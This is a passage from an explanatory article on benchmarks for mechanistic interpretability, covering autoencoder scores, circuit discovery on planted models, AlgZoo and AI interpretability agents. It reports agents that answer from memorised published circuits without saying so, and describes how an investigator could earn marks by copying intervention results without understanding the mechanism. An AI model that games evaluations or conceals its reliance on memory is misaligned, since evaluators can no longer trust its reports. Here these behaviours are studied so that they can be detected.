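They then defined two scores. Coverage measures how well a single feature matches each fact. A feature counts as "on" when its activity exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 60 positions, and a feature is on in 40 positions, including 30 of those 60. The feature is right 75% of the time when it is on and finds 50% of the positions with the knight on f3, which gives an F1 score of 0.6. Coverage is the best feature's F1 score for each fact, averaged over all the facts.

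Board reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. The scorer first uses 1,000 games to find every feature that is right about some fact at least 95% of the time when it is on. In another 1,000 games, it marks a fact as true whenever one of that fact's reliable features is on, then calculates an F1 score for the whole board. Ten features that each detect the knight in a different tenth of the positions would each have a coverage of only 0.18 for that fact, but together they would reconstruct it perfectly.

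The team used these scores to compare ways of training autoencoders. Their own method gradually changes the penalty for using many features until it is close to a count of the features used. This method performed about as well as an existing one that needs more computation.

Karvonen and colleagues concede that both scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, which could matter a lot for Othello. Their paper lists the Othello facts in terms of black and white discs, but OthelloGPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours". If the scoring used literal colours on positions from both players' turns, a perfect "mine" feature would get an F1 score of only about 0.5. The team may have allowed for this, since one of the paper's chess examples is a knight "owned by the player to move". Neither score tests whether the network uses a feature.

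Newer benchmarks work directly on language models, and some replace matching with interventions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature by swapping it between two runs and checking whether the answer changes as a causal diagram predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders scored no better than individual neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a linear mapping to find a variable that the researcher has specified. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because autoencoders are trained without information about which variable will be tested. A trained mapping can also pass swap tests with a variable that the network doesn't normally use, as the example of carrying in two-digit addition showed.

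### Scoring circuits on planted models

An evaluator can use a planted model to check each connection in a proposed circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods this way on InterpBench's 16 main models. Each method ranks a network's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

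Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better (*p* ≈ 0.0004) than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to switch off. A random one of ACDC's 16 scores is higher than a random one of Subnetwork Probing's about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons used a handful of tasks, mostly with circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found no clear difference. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between two inputs did not differ significantly from ACDC.

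This ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary networks. The team calls InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these models won't be faithful on large ones. The small gradients weaken that argument, because a method could fail for a reason specific to planted models.

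Gupta and colleagues could not score ACDC's results on their ordinarily trained networks, because they had no known circuits for these.

Planted models have a smaller part in MIB. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and one planted model that performs the indirect object task. Only the planted model has a known circuit, so it is the only one on which Mueller and colleagues can score connections as right or wrong. For the others they measure faithfulness, based on the gap between the logits of the right answer and an alternative:

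faithfulness = (gap for the circuit − gap with everything removed) / (gap for the full model − gap with everything removed)

If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything removed and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit with a gap of 5 would score 1.25, which can happen because it leaves out parts of the model that reduce the gap. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose, so MIB calculates two results from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour.

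Mueller and colleagues note that nobody knows the best or worst possible values of these areas for a real model. Researchers can therefore use them to compare methods, but not to tell how much of the true circuit a method has found.

### Models without a published explanation

Evaluators don't need an explanation as the answer key if they ask for a quantity that anyone can measure. ARC takes this approach with AlgZoo, which has four families of models, each for a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks, which read numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

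ARC compares two ways of estimating a model's accuracy, one based on its weights and the other on random testing, by their squared error for the same amount of computation. Because an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the error over many noisy versions. Its open challenge is to match random testing on the 432-parameter model, and it would consider success a major breakthrough.

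ARC also uses a stricter standard called surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of information an explanation has to take from the weights. For the 10-parameter model, the explanation uses the signs of ten weights and whether four of them are larger than 1, which are yes-or-no facts of one bit each. Four comparisons between coefficients add 4 bits. The explanation also needs two pairs of coefficients to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds about 22 bits and brings the total to about 40. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it, and considers 40 a plausible match here.

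This standard penalises explanations that just list cases. For the 10-parameter model, ARC checked every region of inputs separately, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the same approach would need far more bits on a larger model. But an investigator can understand a good deal about a model and still get no credit, as happened to ARC with the 432-parameter model.

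In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, participants try to work out the algorithm a small network uses to do a simple task. Each puzzle provides the trained weights and a starter notebook. One network counts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten. Another puzzle has two transformers that find the largest number in a list. One has a single layer and handles single digits, and the other has two layers and reads two-digit numbers digit by digit. The puzzles paused from June to August 2026, and the next is due in September.

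A newly trained network is useful for testing AI investigators because its solution can't be in their training data. An investigator could still guess some solutions from published work. For example, one that had read Gross and colleagues' account of transformers that find the largest of four numbers might propose the same mechanism for a new network without examining it. Someone also has to decide whether the proposed algorithm is right, which again requires choosing an answer key.

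### Marking a report on the pizza network

Suppose an evaluator gives three investigators Model A, the pizza network from Zhong and colleagues. The network adds modulo 59, and its main circles are at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. One investigator calls it a "clock", another a "pizza" and the third an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". Their scores depend on what the evaluator's answer key contains.

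| Answer key | "Clock" | "Pizza" | "Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct sums | Right | Right | Right |
| The name Zhong and colleagues gave the algorithm | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Any description of the same general strategy | Right | Right | Right |
| How the logits depend on *a* − *b* | Wrong | Right | Incomplete |
| The results of interventions | No mark yet | No mark yet | No mark yet |

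Under the second key, the third investigator loses the mark because their description is broader. If the evaluator took the name from McCracken and colleagues instead, only that investigator would give the expected answer. Under the third key, the clock and the pizza count as versions of one strategy, so an investigator who mistakenly calls Model A a clock loses no marks. The fourth key distinguishes them, but only because the evaluator decided that the dependence on *a* − *b* matters.

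To get marks on the last answer key, investigators have to predict what the network will do when someone alters it, rather than give a name, as in this example.

1. Run the network on 7 + 33, which makes 40.
2. In the vectors for 7 and 33, replace the two coordinates of the frequency-17 circle with the coordinates that 20 has on that circle. Leave the other circles alone.
3. Predict how the logit for 40 will change.

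The replacement keeps the sum the same on every circle, because 20 + 20 is also 40. By the clock formula, each circle contributes 1 to the logit for 40 before and after the change, so the total stays at 3. By the pizza formula, the contributions also depend on the distance between the two inputs. For 7 and 33, the three circles contribute 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, a total of 0.90. After the replacement, the inputs coincide on the frequency-17 circle, so its contribution rises to 1 and the total to 1.87. The pizza investigator should therefore predict that the logit will roughly double. (These figures assume that the circles have equal weight and ignore the smaller accompanying circles. The evaluator would run the checkpoint to get the actual result.)

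Both formulas predict that 40 will remain the network's answer, so the evaluator has to record the logits to tell them apart. The approximate theorem is not detailed enough to give a prediction here. If the third investigator adds that the two phases in each neuron are equal, the pizza's distance factor follows, and the prediction is the same as the pizza formula's. The mark depends on correctly predicting the doubling, so an investigator who says "clock" can still earn it, and saying "pizza" without being able to apply it is not enough.

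Other questions would test what the three accounts have in common. For instance, if only the frequency-44 circle is left, the wrong answers with the highest logits should be 4 above and 4 below the right one. All three investigators could predict this once they had found the frequency.

An investigator who can run the network can pass this kind of marking without understanding anything, by carrying out the intervention and copying down the result. To prevent this, the evaluator could ask for a written rule before choosing the interventions, or limit the computation allowed, as compact proofs do. Asking for the size of each change also helps, because someone guessing between "up", "down" and "the same" would be right a third of the time.

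### AI investigators and published answers

Researchers have often evaluated AI interpretability agents by comparing their explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined the problems with this method in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that researchers had already described in language models. The agent chose its own experiments, averaging 14.2 tool calls per component, and described what each component does. GPT-5 then matched its descriptions with the published ones.

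The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go. When the team asked Claude about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed the circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so the team could easily have missed this.

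Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, which shows that the agent did use the experiments. The stable accuracy below that level is harder to interpret, since the agent may have remembered the answer or may have seen the pattern despite the noise.

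The published answers also had faults. An earlier paper described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this behavior accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score is high when an investigator groups such interchangeable heads together. The agent's best grouping from many runs scored higher than the experts' grouping on three of the five tasks tested, for example 0.30 against 0.16 for a circuit that completes acronyms. But the agent's average score was below the experts' score on every task. The score also measures only whether the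 groups are right, not whether the descriptions of what each group does are right.

Planted models avoid a faulty answer key and make memorisation less likely. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* takes its answer key from the programs used to make 84 InterpBench models, and leaves out the indirect object task because AIs may have memorised it. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. The best version assigned 79% of the 163 components to the correct category out of five.

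The team also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It described the overall task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying AI. But it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the 31 tasks. On 12 others it relied on observation alone, and on the remaining four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An investigator can therefore get credit for identifying the task without knowing anything about the mechanism.

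In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report a clearer benefit from repeated experiments. Their agent proposes competing descriptions of a feature and tests them on targeted prompts, and its descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. Haklay and colleagues found no such gain, but they measured agreement with published descriptions, which does not directly reward careful testing.

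Small naturally trained networks offer another way to avoid memorised answers, because training a new one takes little compute. An evaluator could change the modulus, scramble the labels and start from new random weights. An AI that has read about the clock and pizza algorithms could still look for them, but it would have to examine the new network to find which frequencies that network uses and how closely its phases agree.

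### Tools tuned to waves

A tool can also do well without relying on memory if it has been fitted too closely to one task. If a developer improves a tool by repeatedly testing it on modular addition, the tool might end up applying a Fourier transform to every set of weights and reporting the strongest frequencies. It would score highly on new modular addition networks with any modulus, but it would find nothing useful in a network that picks the largest number in a list.

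A tool that looks for key frequencies could fail even on a closely related task. It would find none in Nguyen's modular multiplication network if it put the numbers in numerical order instead of ordering them by exponent.

A fair test would include networks that use waves and networks that don't, with no labels identifying which is which. S5 networks, planted sorting programs and the transformers that find the largest number could all be used. Untrained networks would be a useful control.

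### From small networks to large language models

HyVE's developers ran a small test of whether its success on planted models carries over to Llama 3 8B. They tried it on ten components that the model uses to add three numbers, and three people rated its descriptions.

| AI running HyVE | Description score on planted models (0 to 1) | Planted tasks identified | Llama components: correct, partly correct, wrong |
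|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 63% | 6, 3, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 75% | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 1, 2, 7 |

Gemini had the best scores on the planted models and by far the worst on Llama. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the answer could be read from the component's activity. In Llama's circuit, the answer can be read from some components even though intervening on them has little effect. This is only one circuit, and newer AIs have replaced all three, but it shows that a ranking based on planted models can reverse on a natural one.

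Addition is the best task for comparing mechanisms as well as scores, because researchers have studied it closely in both small and large models. Two earlier papers on large models seem to disagree about how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models represent numbers as points on a helix, with waves whose periods suit base 10. Nikankin and colleagues' *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a term researchers also use for OthelloGPT's many local rules.

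Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" This is addition modulo 12, and the model represents the months in a circle. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Someone who knew only the small networks might expect it to add by rotating around the circle.

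The main evidence comes from swapping activity between prompts. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. More than 60% of swaps from months to addition gave the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. No swap in this direction made the model answer with a month. The circle of months appeared where the model read the word "August", but no reliable circle appeared at the position where it produces its answer until several layers after the addition.

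The addition happens mainly in one MLP layer, where the team identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As in the small networks, several periods together separate the right answer from its neighbours. When the team switched off the two neurons that respond to whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

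Llama's neurons multiply differently from those in the small networks. Each neuron in its MLP layers computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about months, days and hours, one sum responds to the starting point and the other to the number being added. These neurons can therefore form a product directly, while a ReLU network has to approximate one by combining many neurons.

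Looking at single neurons makes the two earlier descriptions seem less opposed. In questions about time, one of a neuron's two sums is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. This looks like a simple rule, but the outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum's remainder when divided by five. A researcher could therefore report a collection of heuristics after examining the neurons one at a time, or trigonometry after examining their combined output. Feucht and colleagues' results don't establish that these are the same heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found.

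The account is incomplete. The team could steer answers by changing only the waves, but had to make them ten times their normal size, which suggests that other activity also matters. They did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model.

Small networks therefore helped show what to look for in Llama, but they were a poor guide to the particular mechanism it used. The swaps that researchers use on small networks helped to reveal that mechanism, but a tool that could detect only waves with a period of 12 would have missed it.

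Large models may also use several mechanisms for one task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a language model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that a model can use a sound procedure and still give a poor answer. Llama's mistakes with months are a partial example. When its activity on questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", was copied into an addition problem, it produced the correct sum (here 20 + 10 = 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the number into a month.
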